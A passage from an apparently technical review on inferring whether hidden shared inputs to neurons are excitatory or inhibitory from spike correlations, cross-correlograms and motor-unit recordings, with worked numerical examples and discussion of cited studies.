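
Reversing the sign of J reverses the sign of the visible units' mean but leaves their covariance unchanged. If h = −1, the hidden unit is at +1 about 12% of the time. The covariance is 0.09 whether J is 0.5 or −0.5, but the visible units have a mean of −0.35 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. If h = 0, the hidden unit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the visible units' mean is 0 for both values of J.

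Suppose an experimenter doesn't know about the hidden unit and fits a model with only the two visible ones. Huang's approximate method would give a positive direct coupling of about 0.12 between them for either sign of J, although the true coupling is zero. It would also give each visible unit a bias that it doesn't have, and the sign of this bias would change with the sign of J.

So the mean can reveal the sign, but only if we know the direction of the hidden unit's bias, because reversing J and h together changes neither the mean nor the covariance. We also need to know what the visible units would do without the driver. Huang's model sets their own bias to zero, but if that bias were unknown, a mean of −0.35 could just as well come from the units themselves.

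For a driver that is a spiking neuron, the first requirement is easy to meet. If Z counts its spikes, the mean of Z is positive, and a silent cell exerts no push. A linear model then gives

mean of X1 = b1 + a1 × mean of Z,

where b1 is the mean of X1 when the driver is silent. The loading is positive if the actual mean is above b1 and negative if it is below. But an ordinary recording doesn't supply b1, and other inputs can also raise or lower the mean. Shomali, Rasuli and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering hidden network architecture from spiking activities*, found the same difficulty in a more realistic model of neurons. The parameter that described each neuron's individual tendency to fire depended strongly on background noise, and it didn't reliably show whether the shared input was excitatory or inhibitory.

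### The floor effect

Shared excitation and shared inhibition both produce positive correlations, but the correlations can differ greatly in size. As an example, we can divide a recording into short time bins and note whether each of two neurons fires in each bin. Suppose a hidden driver is active in 10% of the bins, and each neuron fires with probability 0.05 when the driver is silent, which is about ten spikes a second in 5-millisecond bins. Given the driver's state, the two neurons fire independently.

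Let q be the fraction of bins in which the driver is active, and let p0 and p1 be the firing probabilities when it is silent and active. The driver's variance is q(1 − q), and its loading on each neuron is p1 − p0, so

Cov(X1, X2) = q(1 − q)(p1 − p0)².

An excitatory driver that raises the firing probability to 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.09 × 0.45², or about 0.018. Each neuron fires in 9.5% of bins and has a variance of 0.086, so the correlation is about 0.21.

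A probability can't fall below zero, so an inhibitory driver can lower a firing probability of 0.05 by at most 0.05. The covariance depends on the square of this change, so even a driver that stops the neurons from firing altogether gives a covariance of only 0.09 × 0.05², or about 0.0002. Each neuron then fires in 4.5% of bins and has a variance of 0.043, which makes the correlation about 0.005, some 40 times smaller than with the excitatory driver. Detecting a correlation this small at two standard errors would take roughly 150,000 independent bins, or more than 12 minutes of recording.

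Shomali and colleagues found the same asymmetry in model neurons whose voltage hovered near the firing threshold. They measured the interaction between two neurons by

θ12 = log[P(1,1) P(0,0) / (P(1,0) P(0,1))],

where P(1,1) is the probability that both fire in a bin, P(0,0) that neither does, and so on. This measure was positive for both kinds of shared input but much smaller for inhibition. In the example above it would be 1.60 for the excitatory driver and 0.12 for the inhibitory one. The gap is narrower than for the correlations but still large.

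Shomali and colleagues found that the asymmetry reverses at high firing rates. If the neurons in the binary example fire with probability 0.95 when the driver is silent, excitation can raise this only to 1, which gives a correlation of 0.005, while inhibition that lowers it to 0.5 gives 0.21. In many recordings from the cortex, firing probabilities are closer to zero. Shomali and colleagues estimated probabilities of 0.1 to 0.5 per 10-millisecond bin for neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, and of 0.015 to 0.03 per 5-millisecond bin in mice.

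Physiologists face a similar problem when they look for direct inhibitory connections. *Identification of excitatory-inhibitory links and network topology in large-scale neuronal assemblies* explains that inhibition appears as a trough in the cross-correlogram, which is visible only if the receiving cell fires often enough. At low firing rates, the method can be about ten times less sensitive to inhibition than to excitation.

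It is tempting to conclude that a strong correlation means shared excitation and a weak one means shared inhibition. Neither follows from the correlation alone, as these four cases show:

| Driver's effect | Bins with driver active | Firing probability, driver silent | Firing probability, driver active | Overall firing probability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong excitation | 10% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.21 |
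| Inhibition with short pauses | 90% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.21 |
| Complete inhibition | 10% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Weak excitation | 10% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

Complete inhibition and weak excitation predict exactly the same data for the two neurons. In both cases, the neurons fire together in 0.225% of bins, exactly one fires in 8.55%, and neither fires in the rest. The driver is also active equally often in both, so knowing its firing rate wouldn't distinguish them. A rarely active but strong excitatory driver could also produce a correlation of 0.005. If it raised the firing probability from 0.05 to 0.5, it would need to be active in only about 0.12% of bins.

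Strong excitation is also indistinguishable from inhibition with short pauses. Shomali and colleagues treat strong interactions as a sign of shared excitation when the spontaneous firing rate (the rate without the shared input) is low. This is sound within their model, where the shared input arrives only occasionally and the spontaneous rate is close to the observed one. But if a driver inhibits the neurons 90% of the time, the observed rate can be low even when the spontaneous rate is high. In the table, the neurons fire in 9.5% of bins under either driver, but without the inhibitory driver they would fire in half of them.

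The floor effect can sometimes rule out inhibition if we know how often the driver is active. Suppose the driver is active in 10% of bins, and two neurons that each fire in 9.5% of bins have a correlation of 0.21. The driver cannot be inhibiting both equally, because it would have to lower each neuron's firing probability by 0.45 from a starting value of 0.14, which is impossible.

### Several drivers at once

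Most neurons share more than one input. The covariance is then a sum with one term for each independent driver, as in the two-driver model earlier:

Cov(X1, X2) = a11 a21 Var(Z1) + a12 a22 Var(Z2) + …

Here a12 is the loading of the first signal on the second driver. The covariance is a single number, so it gives only the total of the drivers' contributions. A total of 0.2 could come from one driver that contributes 0.2, or from two that contribute 0.5 and −0.3.

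A driver that excites both signals and another that inhibits both each raise the covariance, so their effects don't cancel. If the exciter's loadings are both 0.6 and the inhibitor's are both −0.6, each driver contributes 0.36 and the covariance is 0.72.

*Investigating the Correlation–Firing Rate Relationship in Heterogeneous Recurrent Networks* (Barreiro and Ly, 2018) gives a version of this sum for spiking neurons. It applies to spike counts over long time windows, and assumes that small changes in input produce proportional changes in firing rate. The contribution of the shared inhibitory cells is the square of their synaptic strength, times their total activity, times the product of the two neurons' sensitivities to inhibition. A neuron's sensitivity is the change in its firing rate per unit of extra inhibition. Both sensitivities are negative, so their product is positive. The excitatory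 contribution has the same form, but with two positive sensitivities, so it is positive too.

Barreiro and Ly found that shared inhibition contributed the most to correlations across a wide range of their simulated networks. *When do correlations increase with firing rates in recurrent networks?* reports the same result for two simulated networks. Shared inhibition can therefore be important even though the floor effect limits what it can do to a neuron that rarely fires. In one of Barreiro and Ly's networks, the factor that governs the inhibitory contribution could rise or fall with the firing rate, depending on how the neurons differed in threshold and in the inhibition they received. A low firing rate alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate how large the inhibitory contribution is.

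Independent drivers cancel in the covariance only if some push the two signals in the same direction and others push them in opposite directions. Suppose one driver excites both signals with loadings of 0.6, and another excites X1 with a loading of 0.6 but inhibits X2 with a loading of −0.6. They contribute 0.36 and −0.36 to the covariance, so it is zero, even though the two drivers account for 72% of each signal's variance if that variance is 1. If everything is Gaussian, the signals are also independent, and no analysis of the two signals could detect the drivers.

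When the drivers are themselves correlated, an exciter and an inhibitor of both signals can cancel after all. Let their loadings again be 0.6 and −0.6 on each signal, and let r be the correlation between the two drivers. Each signal then receives 0.6(Z1 − Z2) from them, and the covariance is

0.36 × Var(Z1 − Z2) = 0.72(1 − r).

The covariance falls from 0.72 when the exciting and inhibiting drivers are independent to 0.36 when the correlation between them, r, is 0.5, and to 0.07 when r is 0.9. If the inhibitor follows the exciter perfectly, the covariance is zero. Something similar can happen inside a recurrent network. *Decorrelation of Neural-Network Activity by Inhibitory Feedback* reports that negative feedback makes correlations there smaller than the amount of shared input would suggest.

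## Whether the timing of spikes reveals excitation or inhibition

A covariance compares two signals only at the same moment. Excitation and inhibition can follow different time courses, so physiologists have also tried to tell whether a shared input is excitatory or inhibitory from the relative timing of spikes, mostly with the cross-correlogram.

### Building and correcting a cross-correlogram

To build a cross-correlogram, researchers choose one of the two neurons as the reference. For each of its spikes, they measure how much earlier or later the other neuron's spikes came, say within 50 milliseconds on either side. They then count these time differences in bins, perhaps 1 millisecond wide. A spike that came 3 milliseconds after a reference spike adds one to the bin at +3.

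If the two spike trains are unrelated, the spike times of one are random instants relative to the other. *Neuronal Spike Trains and Stochastic Point Processes II. Simultaneous Spike Trains* (Perkel, Gerstein and Moore, 1967) bases its tests of independence on this idea. Every bin has the same expected count, which is the number of reference spikes times the other neuron's firing rate times the bin width. For two neurons that each fire ten times a second for ten minutes, with one-millisecond bins, that is 6,000 × 10 × 0.001 = 60. Chance would move a count by about 8 in either direction, so a count of 100 near zero lag would stand out. The method needs a lot of data, and Toyama (1988) recommends more than several thousand spikes in *Functional Connections of the Visual Cortex Studied by Cross-Correlation Techniques*.

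Spikes also coincide when both neurons respond to the same stimulus. If each neuron fires with probability 0.2 in a particular bin after each of 500 flashes of light, the two will fire together in that bin about 20 times, even if they have nothing in common except the flash. To correct for this, the experimenter pairs the first neuron's record from one flash with the second neuron's record from a different flash. The mismatched pairs still contain the average response to the flash but lose whatever varied from one flash to the next. If the real pairs give 35 coincidences and the mismatched pairs 20, subtraction leaves 15.

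The simplest version of the correction pairs each presentation with the next one. A more thorough version averages over all possible shifts. The tutorial *Joint Peri-Stimulus Time Histogram* explains that this is equivalent to multiplying the two neurons' average responses. If P1(t) and P2(t) are those averages, the amount to subtract at a lag of τ is the sum of P1(t) P2(t + τ) over all times t. Subtracting it leaves the covariance of the two spike trains at each lag. The correction removes only responses that are the same every time, so slow changes in how excitable the neurons are can still affect the result.

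### The classical reading

A spike needs time to travel along an axon and cross a synapse. If the reference neuron directly excites another neuron, the extra spikes come slightly after the reference spikes, and the correlogram has a peak to one side of zero. Direct inhibition produces a trough on that side. An input that branches to both neurons reaches them at about the same time, so either one may fire first and the peak straddles zero. Moore, Segundo and colleagues (1970), in *Statistical Signs of Synaptic Interaction in Neurons*, examined these three arrangements in recordings and computer simulations, and found that each produces characteristic features in the correlogram.

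Toyama gives an example of each from the visual cortex. One pair of cells had a sharp peak that extended only about a millisecond around zero. In a second pair, the peak began 0.6 milliseconds after the reference cell's spikes. A third pair had a trough that began after about 1 millisecond and lasted several tens of milliseconds. Central peaks were the most common finding in his group's own recordings, appearing in 95 of 185 pairs.

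When a central peak overlaps a displaced one, the direct connection is hard to see. Toyama's group avoided this problem by making the recorded cells fire with a chemical stimulant released from the electrode tip instead of a visual stimulus. According to Toyama, this shows only the direct connections, presumably because the chemical doesn't activate the shared inputs.

Ostojic, Brunel and Hakim, in *How Connectivity, Background Activity, and Synaptic Properties Shape the Cross-Correlation*, found in their calculations that the symmetry of a peak generally, but not always, distinguishes shared input from a direct connection. For example, if spikes from a branching axon reach one cell 3 milliseconds later than the other, the peak moves 3 milliseconds away from zero and can look like the effect of a direct connection.

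None of this shows whether a shared input is excitatory or inhibitory. Toyama acknowledges that either kind can make two cells fire together, but argues that synchrony precise to a millisecond means they share strong excitatory inputs, so he calls the pattern "common excitation". Bair, Zohary and Koch are more cautious about neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey's visual cortex, where the central peaks were about ten milliseconds wide. They argue that common excitation and common inhibition might both contribute significantly to these peaks.

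### Why excitation might give a narrower peak

There is a physiological reason to expect Toyama's rule to work. An excitatory input causes a brief rise in voltage, called an excitatory postsynaptic potential (EPSP), which climbs quickly and fades slowly. The cell is most likely to cross its firing threshold during the climb. Fetz reported that in recordings from motoneurons and cortical cells, an EPSP produces a correlogram peak that largely resembles the EPSP's derivative (its rate of change), so the extra spikes are concentrated in a period shorter than the EPSP. Inhibition prevents spikes for a while, and the cells resume firing at less precise times.

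A simple linear model makes it clear what this argument depends on. Let k1(s) be the change in the first neuron's firing rate s milliseconds after a spike from the shared source, and k2(s) the same for the second neuron. If the source fires at random times with an average rate of ν, and its effects are small enough to add up, the covariance of the two spike trains at lag τ is

C(τ) = ν ∫ k1(s) k2(s + τ) ds.

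Replacing k1 and k2 with −k1 and −k2 doesn't change the integral at any lag. An inhibitory input whose effect is the exact negative of an excitatory input's therefore produces the same correlogram. This extends the earlier result for covariances to every lag.

The widths can differ only if the effects have different time courses or the linear model fails. Suppose an excitatory source raises both firing rates by a constant amount for 3 milliseconds, and an inhibitory source lowers them by a constant amount for 15. Each source produces a triangular peak in the correlogram, which falls to zero 3 milliseconds from the center for the excitatory source and 15 milliseconds from it for the inhibitory one. But an excitatory source that raised the rates by the same amount as the inhibitory source lowered them, also for 15 milliseconds, would produce the same wide peak.

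Ostojic and colleagues tested a linear approximation on simulated neurons with a direct connection. The approximation was very accurate when the receiving neuron had a noisy background input, but large inputs caused errors when the noise was low. It also missed an asymmetry between the correlograms for excitation and inhibition, so correlograms from real neurons may contain some information about the sign that the approximation leaves out. Measuring how much requires an experiment in which the sign of the shared input is known.

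### Known inputs in rat motoneurons

Türker and Powers (2001) did such an experiment in *Effects of common excitatory and inhibitory inputs on motoneuron synchronization*. They recorded from hypoglossal motoneurons, which control the tongue, in slices of rat brainstem. They injected a steady current to make each cell fire repeatedly, and added random noise to imitate the barrage of synaptic input a motoneuron receives in a living animal.

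They added to this a "common input" of their own design, which was the sum of 6 to 300 trains of brief current pulses shaped like excitatory synaptic currents, inhibitory ones or a mixture. They injected the same waveform into the same cell several times, each time with different background noise, and then built cross-correlograms between the cell's spikes on different trials. One cell thus served as both members of a perfectly matched pair, and the only fluctuation the two shared was the known waveform.

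Both excitatory and inhibitory common inputs produced a clear central peak, which was larger and narrower for excitation than for inhibition. Toyama's rule relies on this difference, but it is a difference in degree. An experimenter who sees a single peak of intermediate size and width has no peak of known sign to compare it with. Türker and Powers concluded that the correlogram indicates the effective strength of the net common input but not its sign.

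The number of trains also matters. A few large pulses make a lopsided waveform, with occasional sharp deflections in one direction, while the sum of many independent trains is closer to a symmetric Gaussian fluctuation. If the trains are alike, the skewness of their sum falls with the square root of their number, so a sum of 300 is about one-seventh as skewed as a sum of 6. As the previous section showed, the joint distribution of two signals does not reveal the sign of a symmetric driver. Spike timing does not reveal it either if the excitatory and inhibitory pulses have mirror-image time courses and the steady current compensates for the difference in their averages.

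Türker and Powers also tried the perispike frequencygram. Like the correlogram, it lines up the second neuron's spikes with those of the reference neuron, but it plots the discharge rate at each spike instead of counting spikes. The discharge rate is 1 divided by the time since that neuron's previous spike. A cell that fires steadily at 10 spikes a second has intervals of 100 milliseconds. If excitation brings a spike forward by 10 milliseconds, the interval shrinks to 90 and the plotted rate rises to 11.1. If inhibition delays the spike by 10 milliseconds, the rate falls to 9.1. In principle, then, the frequencygram responds differently to excitation and inhibition.

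Common excitation raised the discharge rate around time zero, where the correlogram had its narrow peak. Common inhibition often caused little or no change there. A frequencygram has a point only where the cell fires, so a spike that inhibition prevents leaves a gap rather than a low value. The frequencygrams for excitation and inhibition often looked quite different, but Türker and Powers could unambiguously distinguish net excitation from net inhibition only under some restricted conditions. A flat frequencygram is particularly hard to interpret, because excitation too weak to visibly change the rate would also produce one.

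### Discharge rate and the size of the inputs

As the previous section showed, the strength of a correlation doesn't prove whether the shared input is excitatory or inhibitory. Türker and Powers (2002), in *The effects of common input characteristics and discharge rate on synchronization*, give a further reason not to infer this from the height of a peak. They used the same kind of cell and varied the steady current to make it fire at 5 to 22 spikes a second.

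They first looked at individual EPSPs. Large, infrequent EPSPs were each more likely to trigger an extra spike when the cell was firing slowly, while small, frequent ones were more likely to do so when it was firing quickly. They then repeated the same train of EPSPs while the cell fired at different background rates and measured the resulting synchrony.

With large EPSPs, synchrony declined as the discharge rate increased, however it was normalised. With many small EPSPs, which is closer to what motoneurons normally receive, some indices of synchrony rose with the discharge rate, some fell and two were stable. One of the stable indices, E, divides the number of synchronous spikes by the number of spikes in the slower train. The other, S, divides it by the total in both trains. If two neurons fire 6,000 and 9,000 spikes, with 300 synchronous spikes beyond those expected by chance, E is 0.05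 and S is 0.02.

A low peak may therefore be due to the cells' discharge rate. E and S are better for comparing the strength of synchrony across recordings with many small inputs, but they still count synchronous spikes, which excitatory and inhibitory common input both produce.

### What else changes the width of a peak

The width of a central peak would be good evidence for the sign if little else affected it. In fact, at least four other things do:

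- Background noise makes peaks wider. Fetz found that extra synaptic noise broadens the peak from an EPSP, although the peak's area stays proportional to the size of the EPSP.
- Slow synapses have a similar effect. In the simulations by Ostojic and colleagues, the peak from a direct connection came later when the synaptic current decayed more slowly, because the correlogram is a smoothed copy of that current.
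- The discharge rate matters because, in the same model neurons, the response to an input fades faster when the cell fires at a higher rate. This should make the peak from a shared input narrower.
- Loose synchrony among the presynaptic cells spreads the peak out, even if each of them excites its target quickly.

Loose synchrony between inputs can greatly widen a correlation peak. Suppose a branching excitatory axon produces spikes in two motoneurons, and the time differences between those spikes have a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. If the axon is replaced by two source cells, one for each motoneuron, that fire around the same event but with independent timing errors with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds each, the standard deviation of the time differences becomes √(2² + 10² + 10²), or about 14 milliseconds. The peak is about seven times wider, although the input is just as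 excitatory. The peaks of 40 to 60 milliseconds that Kirkwood and colleagues attributed to synchronised inputs could arise in this way.

Narrow peaks are better evidence of excitation than wide peaks are of inhibition, but there are exceptions. Some inhibitory synapses barely change the voltage but weaken other inputs by opening channels that let charge leak out of the cell, an effect called shunting. Ostojic and colleagues found that a direct shunting connection could produce a trough as brief as the synaptic current and considerably faster than the effects of ordinary current changes. By the formula above, a shared inhibitory input with such a brief effect would produce a narrow central peak, though perhaps a very small one.

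Excitation remains the more likely explanation for Toyama's millisecond-wide peaks. The direct inhibition he recorded in the same cortex lasted tens of milliseconds, and a shared input with that time course could hardly produce such a sharp peak. But this inference depends on how long inhibition lasts in those cells, which could differ in another circuit or at another kind of synapse. A peak width of ten milliseconds or more does little by itself to distinguish excitation from inhibition.

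### Shared inhibition in simulated neurons

Türker and Powers saw a clear peak from common inhibition. But in Stroeve and Gielen's simulations (*Correlation Between Uncoupled Conductance-Based Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, 2001), common inhibition alone barely synchronised two neurons.

Stroeve and Gielen modeled two neurons with no connection to each other, each with 120 excitatory inputs firing at 100 spikes a second and 120 inhibitory inputs. They varied the firing rate of the inhibitory inputs and the fraction of each kind of input that the neurons shared, then measured the correlation between output spikes at zero lag, in half-millisecond bins. The correlation reached at most 0.092 with shared excitation alone, when the neurons shared all their excitatory inputs, and at most 0.026 with shared inhibition alone.

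Their explanation is that a neuron needs excitation to reach its threshold. If the two neurons receive independent excitation, each fires when its own excitation happens to be strong, even though common inhibition gives both the same baseline. Common inhibition was much more effective when the neurons also shared excitation, because both were at about the same distance from threshold when the same excitatory input arrived. When the neurons shared half of each kind of input, the correlation was 77% higher than when they shared only excitation.

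This makes it hard to divide a correlation into an excitatory and an inhibitory part. In the linear model, the contributions of independent drivers add up, but in these simulations the effect of common inhibition depended strongly on how much excitation the neurons shared. Inhibition that the neurons didn't share also affected the correlation. As the rate of this unshared inhibition increased, the correlation from common excitation first rose, because spikes then required several excitatory inputs to coincide, and fell again above about 75 spikes a second.

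The low value for common inhibition needs careful interpretation because it is the height of the correlogram in one very narrow bin. If inhibition spreads the same number of synchronous spikes over a peak five times as wide, that height is only a fifth as large. This may partly explain why Barreiro and Ly, who counted spikes over long windows, found shared inhibition to be so important in their networks. Stroeve and Gielen's inhibitory synapses also had no effect on a cell at its resting voltage, whereas Türker and Powers injected a current whose size didn't depend on the voltage.

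Stroeve and Gielen also looked at inputs that fire in synchrony. When 20% of the excitatory inputs were shared, the correlation was 0.013 if the inputs fired independently, but about 0.06 if the correlation among them was just 0.1. A tall peak may therefore come from a few shared inputs that fire together, and its height indicates neither the number of shared connections nor their sign.

### Inferring inhibition from human motor units

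Recent studies of human muscles claim to detect inhibition in the spikes of motor units by adding evidence that a single correlogram lacks.

Hug, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2025), in *Non‐homogeneous distribution of inhibitory inputs among motor units*, used pain to change the input to motor units. Volunteers pushed against a force gauge with one leg at 30% of their maximum strength, before, during and after a painful injection of salt water into the fat pad below the kneecap. The researchers placed 256 electrodes over a thigh muscle and followed the same motor units through all three conditions, up to 53 in one person. They could therefore compare each unit's discharge rate during pain with its own rate without pain, a baseline that ordinary recordings lack.

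Discharge rates fell on average during pain, but between 14.8% and 24.8% of the units didn't slow down, and some sped up. One possible cause was a change in persistent inward currents, which amplify a motoneuron's response to its inputs and which chemicals released from the brainstem can strengthen. To check, Hug and colleagues used one unit's rate to estimate the input to another, and compared the estimates when the second unit started and stopped firing. Inhibition also affects this measure, so they examined how far each unit's rate departed from a straight line as the force increased. They found no significant change in the chemical regulation of these currents.

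The proportion of input that the motor units shared also fell during pain. Hug and colleagues estimated this from how closely groups of units fluctuated together at frequencies up to 5 cycles a second, a measure that doesn't depend on the sign. They then simulated pools of motoneurons with different distributions of inhibition. The results supported the idea that inhibition was stronger in some motoneurons than in others, and that its strength didn't strictly depend on their size.

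The inference to inhibition is reasonable but indirect, because weaker excitation could also lower the discharge rate. The inference rests on the traditional view that pain inhibits motoneurons, on ruling out one alternative, and on the fit of the simulations. The common fluctuations became weaker while inhibition was apparently increasing, so a search for increased synchrony would have missed the change.

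Dernoncourt, Avrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic inference of homonymous and heteronymous recurrent inhibition in human muscles*, studied a circuit already known to be inhibitory. Motoneurons send side branches to Renshaw cells in the spinal cord, which then inhibit motoneurons. Shortly after a motoneuron spikes, its neighbours should therefore be less likely to fire. Because the recorded spike marks when the inhibition begins, this case is closer to a direct inhibitory connection than to a hidden common driver.

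Dernoncourt and colleagues used a variant of the correlogram that counts only the nearest spike before and after each reference spike. It typically had a central peak with a trough on either side. In simulations that varied only the strength of recurrent inhibition, that strength explained 97% of the variation in trough area. But common input also affected the troughs, and inhibition also affected the peak. In one comparison, weak inhibition with strong common input at 15 to 35 cycles a second gave almost the same correlogram as strong inhibition with weak common input at those frequencies. They call the task of separating inhibition from common input using these features "ill-posed".

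To estimate which combinations of causes were plausible, they ran 12,000 simulations with different strengths of inhibition and common input, and trained a neural network on the results. Given the area and timing of the troughs, the height of the peak and the mean firing rate, the network returns a probability distribution over the possible causes. In new simulations from the same model, its best estimates of the strength of inhibition had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the true values, but it could not recover the frequency of the common input.

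The sign of the inhibition is an assumption of the model, since every simulated Renshaw cell inhibits its targets. The common input is a current that fluctuates around a steady level, and the method does not divide it into excitation and inhibition.

Dernoncourt and colleagues applied the network to 1,669 motor units from six men, who contracted six muscles at 10% and 40% of maximum strength. At the lower force, recurrent inhibition was weakest in a hand muscle, as earlier work had suggested. At the higher force, it had probably decreased in that muscle and in two lower-leg muscles, and increased in two thigh muscles. When they reran the simulations with the estimated causes, the troughs were too large, but the differences between muscles and forces were mostly right, so the relative comparisons are more trustworthy than the absolute strengths. Checking the estimates against biology would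 require recording many motoneurons at once while also measuring the Renshaw cells' output or selectively controlling the inhibition. Dernoncourt and colleagues know of no dataset that meets these requirements.

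## Correlation without shared input, and shared input without correlation

The size of the correlation between two neurons is a poor guide to how much input they share, even setting aside whether that input excites or inhibits them. Two neurons can share nearly all their input and still fire mostly at different times. Neurons from two groups with few connections between them can also be almost as correlated as neurons within one group.

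### Nearly identical inputs

Binder and Powers (2001), in *Relationship Between Simulated Common Synaptic Input and Discharge Synchrony*, controlled the shared input by injecting noisy currents into motoneurons in the spinal cords of cats. Any two current waveforms were either completely different or had a known percentage of their elements in common. The researchers built cross-correlograms between the spikes that the different waveforms produced.

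Synchrony rose with the percentage of shared input, but not in proportion to it. When the cells shared more than 90% of their simulated input, only about 25 to 45% of their spikes were synchronous. A synchrony of 35% could therefore reflect more than 90% shared input.

Because each spike resets the voltage, the time of the next one depends on when the last one came. With steady input, a cell that fires 10 times a second and one that fires 10.5 times drift out of step and back every two seconds. To keep them synchronized, shared fluctuations in their input have to repeatedly realign their spikes. Binder and Powers found in a simple model neuron that small variations in threshold and firing rate greatly reduce synchrony, particularly when the cells share most of their input.

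### Firing rate and type of cell

For weaker sharing, de la Rocha and colleagues derived a formula in 2007, which Negro and Farina apply to motoneurons in *Factors Influencing the Estimates of Correlation between Motor Unit Activities in Humans*. Each cell receives a steady current plus noise of strength σ², and a fraction c of that noise is common to both cells. The correlation ρ between their spike trains is then

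ρ = κ c,

where κ depends on the steady current, the noise and the firing rate.

Counting spikes over long time windows shows where κ comes from. Let b be the slope of the curve that relates a cell's firing rate to its input current. A slow rise in the shared current raises both firing rates in proportion to b, so the covariance of the two spike counts grows by c σ² b² for each second of the window. The variance of each count grows by ν CV² per second, where ν is the firing rate and CV is the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their mean. For two identical cells, the ratio gives

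κ = σ² b² / (ν CV²).

If σ² and CV are both 1 in suitable units, cells firing at 5 spikes a second where the slope is 1 have a κ of 0.2. A stronger steady current that moves them to 20 spikes a second, where the slope is 3, raises κ to 0.45. If the cells share 20% of their noise, the correlation rises from 0.04 to 0.09, although they share as much input as before.

Subtracting chance coincidences doesn't remove this effect, because the effect comes from how cells turn current into spikes. Experimenters can't correct for it by dividing by κ either, because they can't reliably measure the mean and variance of the synaptic current in a person's motoneurons. The formula applies when c is below about 0.3, and the dependence on firing rate tends to vanish when cells share much more input.

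Negro and Farina looked for the effect in a muscle that moves the little finger. Recordings from eight men holding a weak contraction yielded 94 motor units and 477 pairs with significant synchrony. In seven of the men, the number of excess synchronous spikes per second varied significantly with the pair's firing rate, though firing rate explained at most 19% of the differences between pairs. Dividing the excess by the number of spikes removed the relationship in most of the men. But an index that doesn't vary with firing rate isn't necessarily closer to c, because its scaling factor is also unknown.

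A motoneuron that fires 10 to 20 times a second samples its input too rarely to follow fast fluctuations. Pooling the spikes of several motor units partly solves this. Negro and Farina found a significant shared rhythm at 15 to 30 cycles a second only when they pooled more than one unit on each side of the comparison. But pooling also inflates the correlation, because it averages out each unit's private noise. If every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.2, the averages of two separate groups of five have a correlation of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/5), or 0.56. Pooled recordings are therefore better for finding the frequencies of a shared input than for measuring its strength.

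Correlation also depends on the type of cell. Barreiro, Thilo and Shea-Brown (2011), in *The A-current and Type I / Type II transition determine collective spiking*, simulated pairs of identical neurons and varied the strength of one potassium current. A neuron with a strong current can fire arbitrarily slowly, while one with a weak current jumps from silence to a nonzero minimum rate. For the same fraction of common input, the neurons that jump were more correlated over short time windows but less correlated over long ones. They had a stronger tendency to fire together, but their spikes were negatively correlated at longer lags, and a long window adds up both effects. So which type of cell seems to share more input depends on the time window.

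### The dispute over motor-unit synchrony

In *Synchronization of motor unit firings*, Kline and De Luca (2015) wrote that nobody had shown that common inputs cause synchrony between motor units in voluntary contractions. They argued that this synchrony is a by-product of the units' firing rates and does not come from common inputs at all. They tested this by measuring synchrony while firing rates changed as a contraction went from a lower force to a higher one.

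The formula above suggests that firing rates can change the size of a correlation but can't create one between cells whose inputs are independent, because ρ is zero whenever c is zero. Del Vecchio, Falla and colleagues, in *The relative strength of common synaptic input to motor neurons*, take the conventional position that common synaptic input determines the correlation between motor units' discharge times. Negro and Farina warned in 2012 against inferring changes in common input by comparing contractions at different forces, because a change in force can alter κ and c together.

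Regular firing can still make independent motor units look synchronized in a short recording. Suppose two units each fire about every 100 milliseconds, and their intervals have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. After about 12 spikes, their relative timing will typically have drifted by one whole interval. If the units happen to line up, they can produce a run of coincidences, which may falsely register as synchrony in a test that treats every spike as independent. But chance alignments are as likely at any other lag as at zero, so they can't explain a consistent peak at zero across many pairs.

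A changing force can also produce extra coincidences. If two units each fire at 8 spikes a second for half of a recording and 16 for the other half, their spikes coincide about 11% more often than expected from their average rates, even if the units are independent within each half. This excess would be spread over many lags, and it comes from a common rise in the drive to both motoneurons, which is common input in the functional sense.

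Kline and De Luca wrote about the anatomical inputs that motoneurons share, and they could be right that synchrony measures these poorly. It is much harder to defend the stronger claim that synchrony can occur without any common input, structural or functional.

### Slow changes in excitability

Slow changes in how readily neurons fire can produce a narrow peak in a corrected cross-correlogram. In the earlier example with 500 flashes of light, two neurons each fired with probability 0.2 in one time bin, and the correction for the flash subtracted 20 coincidences. Now suppose the animal is alert for half the flashes and drowsy for the rest. Each neuron fires with probability 0.3 when the animal is alert and 0.1 when it is drowsy, independently of the other.

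The average probability is still 0.2, so pairing records from randomly chosen flashes gives 20 coincidences, as before. But the real pairs give 250 × 0.3² + 250 × 0.1² = 25. The correction therefore leaves an excess of 5, even though neither neuron's spikes affect the other's and the neurons share no rapidly fluctuating input.

More generally, let G be a factor that multiplies both neurons' responses to a given flash and averages 1 over all flashes. If P1(t) and P2(t) are their average responses, the expected excess per flash at lag τ is

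Var(G) × Σ P1(t) P2(t + τ).

In the example, G is 1.5 or 0.5, so its variance is 0.25 and the artefact is a quarter of the 20 coincidences. The sum is the same one the correction subtracts, so the artefact has the same shape as the coincidences due to the flash. If both neurons respond within a few milliseconds of a fixed delay, the false peak is only a few milliseconds wide, even if the animal's alertness changes over minutes.

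An excess with the same shape as the subtracted correlogram may be an artefact, especially if the neurons' total spike counts also rise and fall together from flash to flash. When alert and drowsy periods last for many flashes, pairing each flash with the next one removes most of the artefact, because neighbouring flashes nearly always fall in the same state. Averaging over all possible shifts does not remove it. Neither method helps if excitability changes from one flash to the next.

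Alertness is a common driver in the two-signal model, so the correlation is real. But the narrow peak does not imply that the neurons share a fast synaptic input.

### How feedback cancels shared input

Neurons that share many inputs can also be almost uncorrelated. In a random network of 10,000 neurons where each possible connection exists with probability 0.1, any two neurons have about 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 sources in common, yet the neurons can fire almost independently.

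In *Decorrelation of Neural-Network Activity by Inhibitory Feedback*, Tetzlaff and colleagues compared intact simulated networks with versions that kept all the connections but replaced the spikes arriving through them with independent random spike trains of the same average rate. The neurons had the same shared sources in both versions. Yet slow fluctuations in the population's average activity, which reflect correlations between pairs of neurons, had more than a thousand times less power in the intact version of a purely inhibitory network, and more than ten times less in that of a network with both excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

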